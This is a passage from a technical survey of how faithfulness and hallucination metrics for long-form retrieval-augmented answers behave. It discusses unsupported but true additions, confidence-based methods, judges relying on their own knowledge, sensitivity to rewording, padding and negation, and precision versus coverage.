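The objection to a strict rule is that it penalizes useful explanation. The best evidence comes from *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), in which annotators with biomedical training compared 200 plain-language summaries of medical reviews with the reviews' abstracts. The researchers who wrote each review had also written its summary and abstract. About 44% of the 2,740 summary sentences were explanations, such as definitions and background, and two-thirds of those had no counterpart in the abstract. A strict metric would therefore mark about 29% of all sentences as unsupported, although experts had added them to help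 patients understand.

People answering general questions also write sentences that their documents don't support. In the study that produced SALAD, Chen and colleagues used T5, the entailment model from *TRUE*, to check human-written answers against the documents their writers had collected. The model classified 76% of the sentences as supported, compared with 91% for WebGPT's answers and the documents it had collected. By this measure WebGPT is more faithful than the people it learned from, but its answers aren't necessarily better.

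How much harm a strict rule does depends on how often the additions are true, which varies widely. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found that very few were true. In the data from Fadeeva and colleagues, only 6.2% of the small Llama model's claims were labelled false. Even if all of those were unsupported, only one in ten unsupported claims was false.

That last figure is probably too low. GPT-4o with web search labelled the claims first, and people rechecked all those it had called false or unverifiable but only a sample of those it had called true. About 10% of the sampled "true" labels were wrong. At that rate, about 140 claims are still wrongly labelled true, more than the roughly 110 labelled false. But even if all 140 were false and unsupported, more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims would still be true.

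An "unsupported" flag can therefore mean that a statement is almost certainly wrong in one system and probably right in another. Counting every unsupported statement as a hallucination suits a system that answers from a contract or a drug label, where any addition is unwelcome. For a system that explains things to beginners, it makes more sense to label these statements "unsupported" and assess their truth separately, so that correct additions aren't counted as hallucinations.

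### Where unsupported sentences come from

In SALAD, the amount of unsupported content varied widely by model. Annotators found full support for 95% of WebGPT's sentences, 85% of GPT-3.5's and 61% of Alpaca's, though all three models had the same passages. WebGPT was the only one of the three trained to write long answers from retrieved documents, which may explain its lead.

WebGPT's passages also supported 22% of the sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote without seeing any passages, and 23% of Alpaca's. The models must have produced these sentences from memory, so a supported sentence doesn't prove that a model used its evidence. The remaining sentences were not necessarily false. Chen and colleagues point out that a question can have several valid answers, and that different documents may support each one.

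To find out why models write unsupported sentences when they do have passages, the researchers examined 107 of them by hand. They identified three overlapping causes:

- **Retrieval failure (54%).** The passages do not contain an answer to the question. One user asked why something seems to go by faster the second time you watch it, but the passages explained why time flies when you are busy.
- **Facts not in the documents (72%).** One answer about the stock market added that you can buy shares from a broker or through an online platform, which the passages never mentioned.
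- **Wrong synthesis (14%).** The model combines material from the passages incorrectly. One passage reported that explosions produce larger P waves, a type of seismic wave, than earthquakes do in comparison with their S waves. The answer credited the larger P waves to natural earthquakes.

Chen and colleagues call the additions in the middle group "hallucinated facts," but the sentence about brokers is true. So the category separates outside knowledge from invention no better than a faithfulness score does.

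The percentages also have different bases. Fifteen of the 107 sentences turned out to be labelling errors, which the 54% leaves out and the other two figures include. The published counts for the other 92 sentences show how the causes overlap:

| | Passages could answer the question | Passages could not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts not in the documents | 36 | 41 | 77 (84%) |
| Wrong synthesis | 6 | 9 | 15 (16%) |
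| Total | 42 (46%) | 50 (54%) | 92 |

More than half of the unsupported sentences came from answers to questions that the passages could not answer. A low faithfulness score may therefore reflect poor retrieval as much as unreliable generation. Wrong synthesis accounted for 7 of WebGPT's 17 unsupported sentences, but only 8 of the 75 from the other systems. The numbers are small, but they suggest that as systems stick more closely to their passages, a larger share of the remaining errors will be misreadings, which would make it more useful to separate conflicts from additions.

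### Searching the training data

One way to identify outside knowledge is to look for it in the text the model learned from. Stolfo did this for four families of open models, and defined hallucination accordingly, as text that neither the retrieved passages nor the training data supports. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a long answer from the question and the passages.
2. The T5 checker from *TRUE* compares each sentence with each passage.
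3. A search engine finds the five fragments of training text, each 768 characters long, that are closest in meaning to the sentence.
4. The checker compares the sentence with each fragment.

This sorts sentences into four classes. The examples come from Pythia 12B, a mid-sized open model, answering questions from ASQA. The percentages are approximate because they combine rounded figures from different parts of the paper.

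| | Training data supports it | Training data does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Passages support it** | The names of the four rivers of Eden (25%) | The Brisbane Broncos last won a premiership in 2006 (10%) |
| **Passages do not** | The Sagrada Família will be finished in 2026 (9%) | The Gulf of California connects the Pacific to the Atlantic (56%) |

A faithfulness score misses only the bottom-left class, which is small. The passages did not support about 65% of Pythia's sentences, and the search found a source for only about one in seven of those. Even in responses with at least one correct answer, neither the passages nor the search results supported nearly half of Pythia's sentences, compared with about 25% of Falcon 180B's.

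Stolfo read 50 of the sentences that neither source supported and found false information in 40. In one of those, Kobe Bryant set an earnings record in a season after his retirement. The search therefore helps to isolate inventions, but a sentence in the "neither" class is not necessarily false, since the other 10 had no detectable error.

Some of those sentences may have had sources that the search missed. It checked only five fragments per sentence, one at a time, so it would miss the support for a sentence that combines two of them. For Falcon and another model family, MPT, Stolfo had to search C4, a public web collection, instead of the full training data. C4 accounts for about 60% of MPT's training text and only resembles Falcon's. The checker also makes mistakes. Annotators agreed with it in 82 of 100 cases, which included judgments about both sources.

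Support in the training data is also weak evidence of truth. The fragment about the Sagrada Família gave 2026 as a goal for finishing the church, but Pythia wrote that it "will be finished" then, and the checker accepted the claim. Web text contains many errors too. The method identifies possible sources for a statement, works only for models with open training data, and requires a lot of computation. Preparing a corpus took 12 machines about a day, and searching it for one model's answers on one dataset took 20 machines about 12 hours.

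### Using the model's own confidence

Fadeeva and colleagues avoid searching altogether. Their method, FRANQ, estimates whether a claim is true from how confident the model was when it wrote it. It does this differently depending on whether the passages support the claim:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + [1 − P(supported)] × P(true if unsupported)

AlignScore, the trained checker described earlier, estimates the probability that the passages support a claim. For a supported claim, FRANQ estimates the chance of truth from the probability the model gave the claim's words when it had the question and the passages. For an unsupported claim, the passages are irrelevant, so FRANQ removes them and uses the probability of the same words given the question alone. Fadeeva and colleagues call this measure "parametric knowledge" because the model's knowledge is stored in its parameters.

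The formula cannot use these raw probabilities directly as probabilities of truth. If a claim has ten words and the model gave each one a fairly high probability of 0.8, the product is only 0.11. The main version of FRANQ therefore adds a calibration step, which uses labelled claims to estimate how often claims with a given raw value are true. It does this separately for supported and unsupported claims.

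Invented but plausible numbers for the bread example show the effect. Suppose AlignScore gives both "Yeast is a fungus" and "Yeast dies at 20 °C" a 0.05 probability of support, and each claim has a 0.95 chance of being true if it is supported. The model's confidence is much higher for the fungus claim, so the calibrated chance of being true if unsupported is 0.97 for that claim and 0.60 for the other.

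Fungus: 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.97

Temperature: 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.62

The two claims had the same faithfulness score, but FRANQ ranks the false one as more suspicious.

The researchers tested the method on four small models' long answers to 76 questions. They took 44 of the questions from RAGTruth, choosing those with the most hallucinated claims, and GPT-4 wrote the other 32 on technical subjects such as how solar power generates electricity. The table shows how well several methods picked out false claims, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of flagged claims that are actually false, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random flagging would score about 0.06 for the first two models, because about 6% of their claims were false.

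| Method | Llama 3B | Falcon 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (support only) | 0.075 | 0.104 | 0.068 | 0.061 |
| Parametric knowledge only | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.059 | 0.112 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.124 | 0.162 | 0.102 | 0.096 |
| FRANQ, no calibration | 0.100 | 0.135 | 0.063 | 0.080 |
| FRANQ, one calibration for all claims | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.043 | 0.150 |
| FRANQ, separate calibrations | 0.140 | 0.173 | 0.081 | 0.090 |

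AlignScore's results show the problem most clearly. On the Llama 3B answers, it was good at detecting whether the passages supported a claim, with an AUC of 86%, but barely better than chance at detecting false claims.

FRANQ was better, but far from reliable. The version with separate calibrations scored highest for Llama 3B and Falcon, while the best version for Gemma used a single calibration. For Llama 8B, looking for the word the model was least certain about worked better than any version of FRANQ. Even the highest score, 0.173, means that most flags would be false alarms. Wrong "true" labels in the data may have made every method look worse than it was, since a correct flag on a mislabelled claim would count as a mistake.

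When the researchers tried different measures in the formula for Llama 3B, the choice of measure was critical for unsupported claims, where parametric knowledge worked best, but hardly mattered for supported ones. This fits the data, in which most claims were unsupported.

FRANQ also helps when the passages are wrong, though the evidence comes from questions with short answers. The researchers used GPT-4o to insert errors into half the passages. AlignScore was then slightly worse than random at deciding which of Llama 3B's answers to reject, because an answer that repeats an inserted error is still faithful to its passage. For short answers, FRANQ normally assesses both supported and unsupported claims by how much the model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. In this test, the researchers used parametric knowledge for the supported claims instead, and FRANQ still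 worked.

FRANQ needs a few hundred labelled claims for calibration and access to the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Its main weakness is that a model can be confident in a false claim. If the model has learned a popular misconception, for example, FRANQ will tend to rate it as true.

### Looking up the additions

You and Guo's metric, PlainQAFact, keeps the question-based design of QAFactEval but gives it more to read. A small trained classifier first decides whether each sentence simplifies something in the source or adds an explanation. The metric checks simplifications against the source abstract alone. For explanations, it also retrieves text from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. If a summary explains what a bronchodilator is and the abstract never mentions the word, the metric can still find an answer in the reference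 books. The final score gives every sentence equal weight:

score = (s × nₛ + e × nₑ) ÷ (nₛ + nₑ)

Here *s* and *e* are the average scores of the simplifications and the explanations, and nₛ and nₑ are the numbers of each.

The table compares the AUC of the metric, QAFactEval and a GPT-4o judge. PlainFact is the set of 200 annotated summaries described above, and CELLS supplied another 200 of the same kind. GPT-4o created false versions of both sets by altering every sentence. FareBio contains summaries by seven language models, with errors the models made naturally.

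| Test | QAFactEval | PlainQAFact | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlainFact, whole summaries | 96.4 | 96.4 | 99.2 |
| CELLS, whole summaries | 93.5 | 93.8 | 99.3 |
| PlainFact, explanations only | 79.3 | 83.3 | 88.7 |
| FareBio | 81.6 | 66.1 | 75.7 |

On whole summaries, PlainQAFact scored almost the same as QAFactEval, even though only PlainQAFact looks things up in reference books. These tests are easy because a metric can detect an altered summary from its simplifications alone. The explanations are a fairer test, and on them PlainQAFact led by 4 points, just short of statistical significance. QAFactEval still did surprisingly well, probably because about a third of the explanations could be traced to the abstract.

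A better test of the idea is to change only the source text given to PlainQAFact. On the sentences its classifier labelled as explanations, its AUC was 72.7 with the abstract alone and significantly higher, 81.0, with the reference books added. On whole summaries, looking up every sentence gave a lower AUC (93.2) than looking up only the explanations (96.4), probably because extra text gives the question-answering model more chances to make mistakes. Scoring each summary in one piece instead of by sentence reduced the AUC to 84.7.

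FareBio is the closest of these tests to real long answers, and PlainQAFact did worst there. FareBio has only 33 non-factual summaries, so the result is uncertain and could be no better than guessing. You and Guo partly blame incomplete labels, but QAFactEval scored 15 points higher with the same labels. These tests therefore show that PlainQAFact can recognize errors created on purpose, but not yet that it can recognize the errors models actually make.

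Adapting it to general long answers would require a new classifier and a trustworthy reference collection for every subject users might ask about. Classifying the sentences is hard even for people. In the study by You and Guo, annotators agreed only moderately on which sentences were explanations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

### When the judge adds its own knowledge

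GPT-4o may have led on the medical explanations simply because it already had considerable medical knowledge. That knowledge helps in finding false statements but is a fault in measuring faithfulness, because outside knowledge now affects the verdict instead of the answer. A judge using outside knowledge might pass the sentence saying yeast is a fungus and fail the one about 20 °C, although the passage supports neither.

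Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested for this with altered source documents. They used a dataset of claims from Wikipedia in which each true claim has a false counterpart, along with a document rewritten to agree with the false version. This gives four combinations:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Original document** | Supported | Unsupported |
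| **Altered document** | Unsupported | Supported |

GPT-4o-mini scored how consistent each claim was with the document. It gave the unsupported claim the higher score in only 0.2% of cases with the original documents, but in 3.1% with the altered ones. In that 3.1%, it scored a true but unsupported claim above a false claim that the document supported.

An error rate of 3.1% is low, but the test counts an error only when the judge's knowledge is strong enough to reverse the order of two claims. The gap between the judge's scores for supported and unsupported claims also narrowed significantly, which could cause more mistakes when a judge has to give a yes-or-no verdict. The test also doesn't cover the more common situation in long answers, where the answer adds a claim that isn't mentioned in the passages, so the judge has no conflicting text to counter its own knowledge.

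Yes-or-no verdicts can be much worse. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% on science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, and by at least 8 points in every other test reported for it. The judges mostly failed by rejecting candidates that matched the new reference. When the replacement was something the judge believed, the drop almost disappeared, which is strong evidence that the judge's own knowledge was the cause.

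GPT-5 never lost more than 3 points in these tests. The version of the open model Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering lost 14 points on the science questions, compared with 49 for the ordinary version. But asking judges to reason step by step or giving them more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. The task is simpler than checking a long answer, since the judge only has to compare a candidate answer with a short reference.

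Newer models' stored knowledge can still interfere with how they use a passage. In *Task Matters* (2025), Sun, Bai and Dredze told models to answer only from a passage and ignore their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate when the passage implausibly contradicted its stored knowledge than when the passage agreed with it, the largest gap among the six models tested. The models were answering multiple-choice questions, not judging answers, but a judge also has to accept what a passage says to check an answer against it.

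The leak of outside knowledge into a judge's verdicts would matter most where retrieval is most useful, such as with recent changes, disputed subjects and private documents, because those passages are most likely to differ from what the judge learned in training. Anyone using a judge can test for the leak with a small set of labelled sentences. One test is to change a fact in the passages and see whether the verdict changes. Another is to add true, well-known statements that the passages do not mention and count how many the judge accepts as supported.

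## Scores that change when the meaning does not

The bread answer used earlier to illustrate QAFactEval begins "Yeast eats sugar and gives off oxygen." Suppose the system had written "Yeast eats sugar. Yeast gives off oxygen." The meaning is the same, and so is the error. But with the same invented ratings as before, the score changes:

| Wording | Scores out of 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | yeast 0, sugar 5, oxygen 1 | 2.0 |
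| Two sentences | yeast 5, sugar 5, yeast 0, oxygen 1 | 2.75 |

In the one-sentence version, the question about yeast includes the error about oxygen. Splitting the sentence adds a question, "What eats sugar?", which has a clear answer.

A score that changes when the support does not is a measurement error. The opposite error is a score that stays the same when the support changes. Researchers test for the first by rewording a text without changing its meaning, and for the second by adding or correcting a mistake. Most of their experiments use summaries, and the best-known study of rewording tested QuestEval rather than QAFactEval, so applying the results to long answers takes some inference.

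Better questions would not remove the problem in the bread example. Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions about phrases in 150 summaries. The questions ranged from the shortest possible to ones that repeated almost a whole sentence. No single length located errors better than QAFactEval's own questions. Choosing the best question for each phrase afterwards worked better, but that requires knowing where the errors are.

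### Small errors

Two benchmarks test QAFactEval on small changes. One is *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022), for which annotators inserted a single error into each summary of a CNN or Daily Mail article, for instance by changing "homegrown players" to "foreign players." QAFactEval gave the damaged version a lower score in about 84% of the 889 pairs. In the rest, the score stayed the same or rose.

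QAFactEval did worse when it had to compare different summaries. Its AUC for telling damaged summaries from undamaged ones was only about 71%, though this was the best result among 12 metrics. The score usually moves in the right direction, but only slightly compared with the ordinary differences between texts. This is even clearer with BARTScore, which uses the probability that a summarization model assigns to the text given its source. It ranked over 90% of the pairs correctly, but its AUC was 60% or less. Comparing two drafts of the same answer is therefore safer than comparing answers to different questions.

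QAFactEval was weakest on wrong pronouns and other reference errors, where it ranked 70% of the pairs correctly. Long answers contain many pronouns and other references because each sentence tends to refer back to the one before.

For *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) built the SummEdits benchmark by having ChatGPT make small changes to summaries that people had already checked. Annotators then labelled the edited summaries. Some edits were harmless, such as changing "boosts" to "improves" in a summary of a research paper, while others were damaging, such as changing "limited" data to "abundant" data. On 6,348 edited summaries, QAFactEval's balanced accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 82.4% for GPT-4 and about 91% for people.

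QAFactEval did best on news, at 74.6%, and was close to guessing on U.S. legislation, at 54.4%. It reached 62.4% on meeting summaries written in response to a query, the part of SummEdits most like long-form question answering. It scored 76.5% on damaged summaries with four kinds of error but 59.4% on those with only one, so a long answer with a single small mistake is among the hardest cases for it.

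### Corrections, rewording and padding

Ramprasad and Wallace compared how corrections and harmless rewrites affect metric scores. They used summaries that contained errors, each paired with a version that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 rewrite the faulty summaries in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them, reordering their sentences or replacing words with synonyms. Ideally, a metric's score would rise after a correction and hardly change after a rewrite.

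The researchers tested six metrics: QuestEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck, GPT-4o-mini as a prompted judge, SummaC-Conv (a version of SummaC with a small trained layer) and UniEval, a T5 model that scores a text by answering yes-or-no questions about it. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after corrections. Scores from SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore changed too much after harmless rewrites. Only GPT-4o-mini consistently distinguished corrections from harmless rewrites. The researchers checked only a sample of the rewrites, so some may have introduced new errors, but this would have affected all six metrics.

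QAFactEval would probably respond to corrections better than QuestEval does, though Ramprasad and Wallace did not test this directly. *BUMP* tested the reverse, inserting errors instead of correcting them, and QAFactEval ranked more pairs correctly than QuestEval (84% and 86% in the benchmark's two parts, against 79% and 76%).

They also added an irrelevant sentence from the source to each faulty summary. This raised the scores of every metric except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini, often by as much as correcting the error did. Averaging explains much of this effect, since an error counts for less in a longer text. The increase is reasonable if the score is meant to measure the share of supported sentences, but it misleads readers who take a higher score to mean fewer errors.

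A phrase with no content can raise a score. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and found "the document" and "document discusses" among them. They then tested the fragment "the document discusses" and a longer phrase asserting that the summary agrees with the document. On their own, these phrases scored over 0.2 points higher than real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding either phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. This was often more than the gain from replacing a small model's summaries with those of GPT-4 or Gemini.

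The researchers picked the four examples in the table to illustrate the effect. The last column is the plain average of the claim's score and the phrase's score.

| Metric | Claim alone | Phrase alone | Claim and phrase together | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

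For MiniCheck and UniEval, averaging accounts for the whole increase. The other two scores rose by more than averaging explains, so the phrase may also have changed how those metrics scored the claim itself. Either way, the scores rose because the metrics rate an empty phrase as well supported. Long answers often contain such phrases, for example "The sources discuss several factors," even when no one is trying to raise the score. Scoring each sentence separately would at least keep their high scores from obscuring an unsupported sentence.

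The phrases did not inflate QuestEval's scores. But those scores also barely changed in response to corrections, so their stability here is not much of an advantage.

### Word overlap

Some of these failures may occur because metrics rely on superficial similarity between the text and its source. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict human labels from six simple features, including shared word pairs, shared names and the length of the source relative to the summary. The classifier could not check whether the source supported the summary.

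They then used the classifier to sort new cases by difficulty. A case was easy if the classifier was right and confident, and hard if it was wrong but not especially unsure. The rest were medium. All six metrics did best on the easy cases and substantially worse on the hard ones. From easy to medium cases, the scores of QuestEval and SummaC-Conv fell sharply, while those of UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini fell less.

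Labelling errors probably exaggerate the drop. If an annotator mislabels a simple case, the classifier will seem confidently wrong, so the case will count as hard, and a good metric will be marked wrong for disagreeing with the label too. But this does not explain why some metrics fell so much further than others on medium cases. The test data included sentences from long answers, including the LFQA set used in *MiniCheck*, but the results combine these with summaries.

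Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, measured the reliance on overlap more directly. They calculated each summary's density, which is based on the length of the passages it copies from the source. Scores from DAE, a trained checker that examines the grammatical relations between words, correlated at 0.38 with human ratings of faithfulness but at 0.76 with density. For FactCC, a checker trained on artificially damaged sentences, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.59.

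They also tested how often each metric correctly ranked two summarization systems by faithfulness. The last column covers only systems that were highly faithful and copied relatively little from the source. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Metric | All pairs of systems (%) | Faithful systems that copy little (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |
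| Checker trained to ignore density | 85.3 | 59.2 |

Copying is a useful clue to faithfulness when some systems copy heavily and others invent things, but not when all of them reword their sources. The last row shows results for a checker that the researchers trained to judge faithfulness while discouraging it from learning anything that predicts density. It did better on both comparisons, but all the results come from only 16 systems, and those in the last column come from a subset of the 16.

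The same problem appeared in conversational replies based on Wikipedia passages, which are closer to long answers. A checker built to detect whether evidence supported a reply correlated at 0.37 with human judgments and 0.51 with density. Density predicted the human judgments better than the checker did. This may help explain why K-Precision, which only counts shared words, did so well on answers that stayed close to their passages.

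QAFactEval was not part of this study, and newer checkers such as MiniCheck were trained on examples designed to make word matching useless. But the risk is greatest for the answers LFQA is meant to produce, which explain their passages in plain language. Such an answer may score lower than an equally faithful one that copies the passages.

### Long sources cut into pieces

Several long passages may not fit into a metric's input. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the rewording experiment with sources that averaged between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens. They used summaries of science fiction stories and European human rights judgments, and ScholarQABench, a set of answers to computer science questions. These answers average 43 sentences and draw on several papers, so they are the closest match to long-form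 answers in any of these rewording studies.

The researchers cut the sources down by retrieval before scoring:

1. For each sentence in the text, a language model finds the source sentences closest in meaning.
2. Each of these is expanded into a snippet by adding its neighbours on both sides.
3. The metric scores the sentence against every snippet and keeps the highest score.
4. The sentence scores are averaged.

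MiniCheck was an exception. The researchers could give it the full source because they used a 7-billion-parameter version that accepts up to 32,000 tokens.

GPT-4o rewrote each text in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying it, shortening it, replacing words with synonyms, reducing the vocabulary, introducing negations, and adding an unrelated sentence from the source. The table gives average scores for two of these changes.

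| Metric | Legal: original | Legal: paraphrased | Legal: sentence added | Papers: original | Papers: paraphrased | Papers: sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| SummaC (maximum, then average) | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
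| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Mujahid and colleagues conclude that UniEval and MiniCheck were the most stable metrics, and that AlignScore and the simpler version of SummaC were the least stable. But the averages understate how much UniEval's scores changed, because increases for some texts cancel out decreases for others. When the researchers ignored the direction of each change, UniEval was among the three least stable metrics on both the legal summaries and the stories. MiniCheck had an advantage because it was given the whole source. The other metrics were given retrieved snippets, and rewording a sentence can also change which snippets the retriever finds.

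Scores were steadiest on the answers from ScholarQABench. The researchers suggest this is because several papers often repeat the same evidence, so a reworded claim can still match one of them. A less encouraging explanation is that many of the scores were already so low that they had little room to fall. Another is that the answers are about ten times as long as the legal summaries. If each sentence's score fluctuates independently, an average over 43 sentences will vary only about a third as much as one over four, so the score for a whole answer can be stable even when the scores for its sentences are not.

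The amount of context a metric receives can affect its score more than the wording does. On ScholarQABench, AlignScore's average rose from 0.15 with single source sentences to 0.27 with two neighbouring sentences on each side. On the legal summaries, it rose from 0.36 to 0.64. The two SummaC metrics changed much less because they compare individual sentences. MiniCheck's average on the stories was 0.15 with one neighbouring sentence on each side, but 0.56 in the main test, where it apparently had the whole story. These scores changed even though the texts and sources were the same, so a threshold chosen with one retrieval setting may be useless with another. Nobody labelled whether the sources supported these texts, so it is unclear which setting gave more accurate scores.

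The researchers also looked at dense claims, meaning general statements that resemble many parts of the source. Denser claims scored lower on the legal summaries and, less strongly, on the stories. A sentence that condenses a whole argument may have no single snippet supporting it, and the procedure never combines snippets. The pattern reversed on ScholarQABench for many metrics, especially UniEval and MiniCheck, perhaps because several papers make the same general point. In a long answer, a claim that every passage repeats should therefore be easier to verify than one that combines a fact from each passage.

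### Negation

Negation produced the largest score changes in the long-document study. On ScholarQABench, UniEval's average score fell from 0.73 to 0.32, and MiniCheck's fell from 0.32 to 0.19. Mujahid and colleagues count these drops as a weakness of the metrics because GPT-4o was supposed to add negations without changing the meaning.

Negation evidently did change the meaning in many cases. One original answer, about simulating fluids with neural networks, states that the type of model used depends mainly on the nature of the physical problem, and the negated version states that it does not. An entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original text, compared with at most about 5% for any other kind of rewrite. The researchers argue that the negated sentences may preserve the overall meaning when read together, but that is hard to accept for this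 example. A large drop in score may therefore be correct. AlignScore, which fell only from 0.21 to 0.20, may have been the metric that failed, although its score was already low.

Ramprasad and Wallace give a better example of harmless negation, in which a summary's statement that the author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day was rewritten to say that the author "did not realize" it was not on that day. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to rewrites like this. Long answers that correct a misconception will probably cause the same problem, because they often explain what is not true, while the passages may state the same fact positively.

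### Are prompted judges steadier?

In the experiments by Ramprasad and Wallace, GPT-4o-mini was the steadiest metric. It responded to corrections, mostly ignored harmless rewording and was hardly affected by empty phrases. A judge that considers the whole text at once does not have to average sentence scores, and it can ignore phrases that add nothing. Xian and colleagues similarly found that word-overlap metrics tended to penalize longer answers, while language-model judges showed no significant bias of this kind. But their study compared answers with human-written references, so it did not measure whether retrieved passages supported the answers.

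Prompted judges give steadier scores, but they cost far more to run than small trained checkers and sometimes rely on their own knowledge instead of the source. They can also miss small errors. In *SummExecEdit* (2024), a later benchmark of edited summaries, the best detector was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an accuracy of 73%. Newer models may well do better.

A judge's score also depends on how faithfulness is defined. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, a toolkit that counts an answer as faithful if it does not contradict the passages. Answers written from retrieved passages scored about 0.90. Without any passages, the score rose to 0.978 because the answers had nothing to contradict.

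RAGAS requires support for every claim, so it can lower a system's score for admitting that its passages lack some information. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested RAGAS on 20 answers to questions that the available text covered only in part. RAGAS gave every answer less than full marks, including five that a person had judged free of unsupported claims. It counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim.

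In the same pilot study, replacing the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised the measured rate of added claims in the same answers from 0.25 to 0.56 for Haiku and from 0.26 to 0.41 for a Llama model. Haiku, which had looked as faithful as the Llama model, now looked clearly worse. Haiku may have been lenient toward its own answers, but the researchers could not separate this from differences in how the two models write. Anyone who upgrades a judge therefore has to rescore the old answers before comparing them with new ones.

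## Answers that are faithful but incomplete, irrelevant or false

A judge could ignore harmless rewording, catch every unsupported claim and still give full marks to a bad answer. The earlier invented passage about bread can illustrate this: "Yeast eats the sugar in dough. The only gas it gives off is carbon dioxide, which makes the dough rise."

| Problem | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| It omits what matters | Why does bread dough rise? | "Yeast eats the sugar in dough." |
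| It does not address the question | Which gas makes bread dough rise? | "Yeast eats the sugar in dough." |
| It repeats an error in the evidence | Which gas makes bread dough rise? | "Oxygen makes the dough rise," from a copy of the passage with "oxygen" misprinted for "carbon dioxide" |

All three answers follow from their passages, so a perfect faithfulness score is correct for each. The first two are the same sentence, which partially answers one question and is irrelevant to the other. QAFactEval doesn't take the question as input, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

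### Precision and coverage

Faithfulness scores measure precision, which depends only on what an answer contains. Coverage also depends on what it leaves out, and F1 combines the two:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

coverage = relevant facts that the answer states ÷ all relevant facts

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so an answer with perfect precision still scores low if it covers very little of what it should.

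Suppose an explanation of why dough rises needs three facts: yeast eats sugar, yeast gives off carbon dioxide, and the gas makes the dough rise.

| Answer | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yeast eats the sugar in dough." | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 | 0.50 |
| "Yeast eats the sugar in dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which makes the dough rise. The process takes two hours." | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 | 0.86 |

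A single supported sentence gets a perfect faithfulness score, so it ranks above an answer that explains the whole process but includes an unsupported time. F1 reverses this ranking because it combines faithfulness with coverage. But measuring coverage requires a list of the relevant facts, and most open questions have no such list.

### A benchmark where every fact is known

Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, avoided this problem by using timing data from Formula 1. Fixed rules turned the records of 157 races into 7,253 cases, most of them decisions for a model to explain, such as when a driver stopped for new tyres. The same rules listed the checkable facts about each decision, including the laps of the pit stops, the tyre types and the outcome. A language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program compared them with the data.

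The main comparison used a sample of 207 cases in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table gives the results for two of the languages.

| Model | Portuguese: precision | Coverage | F1 | English: precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 |
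| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 |

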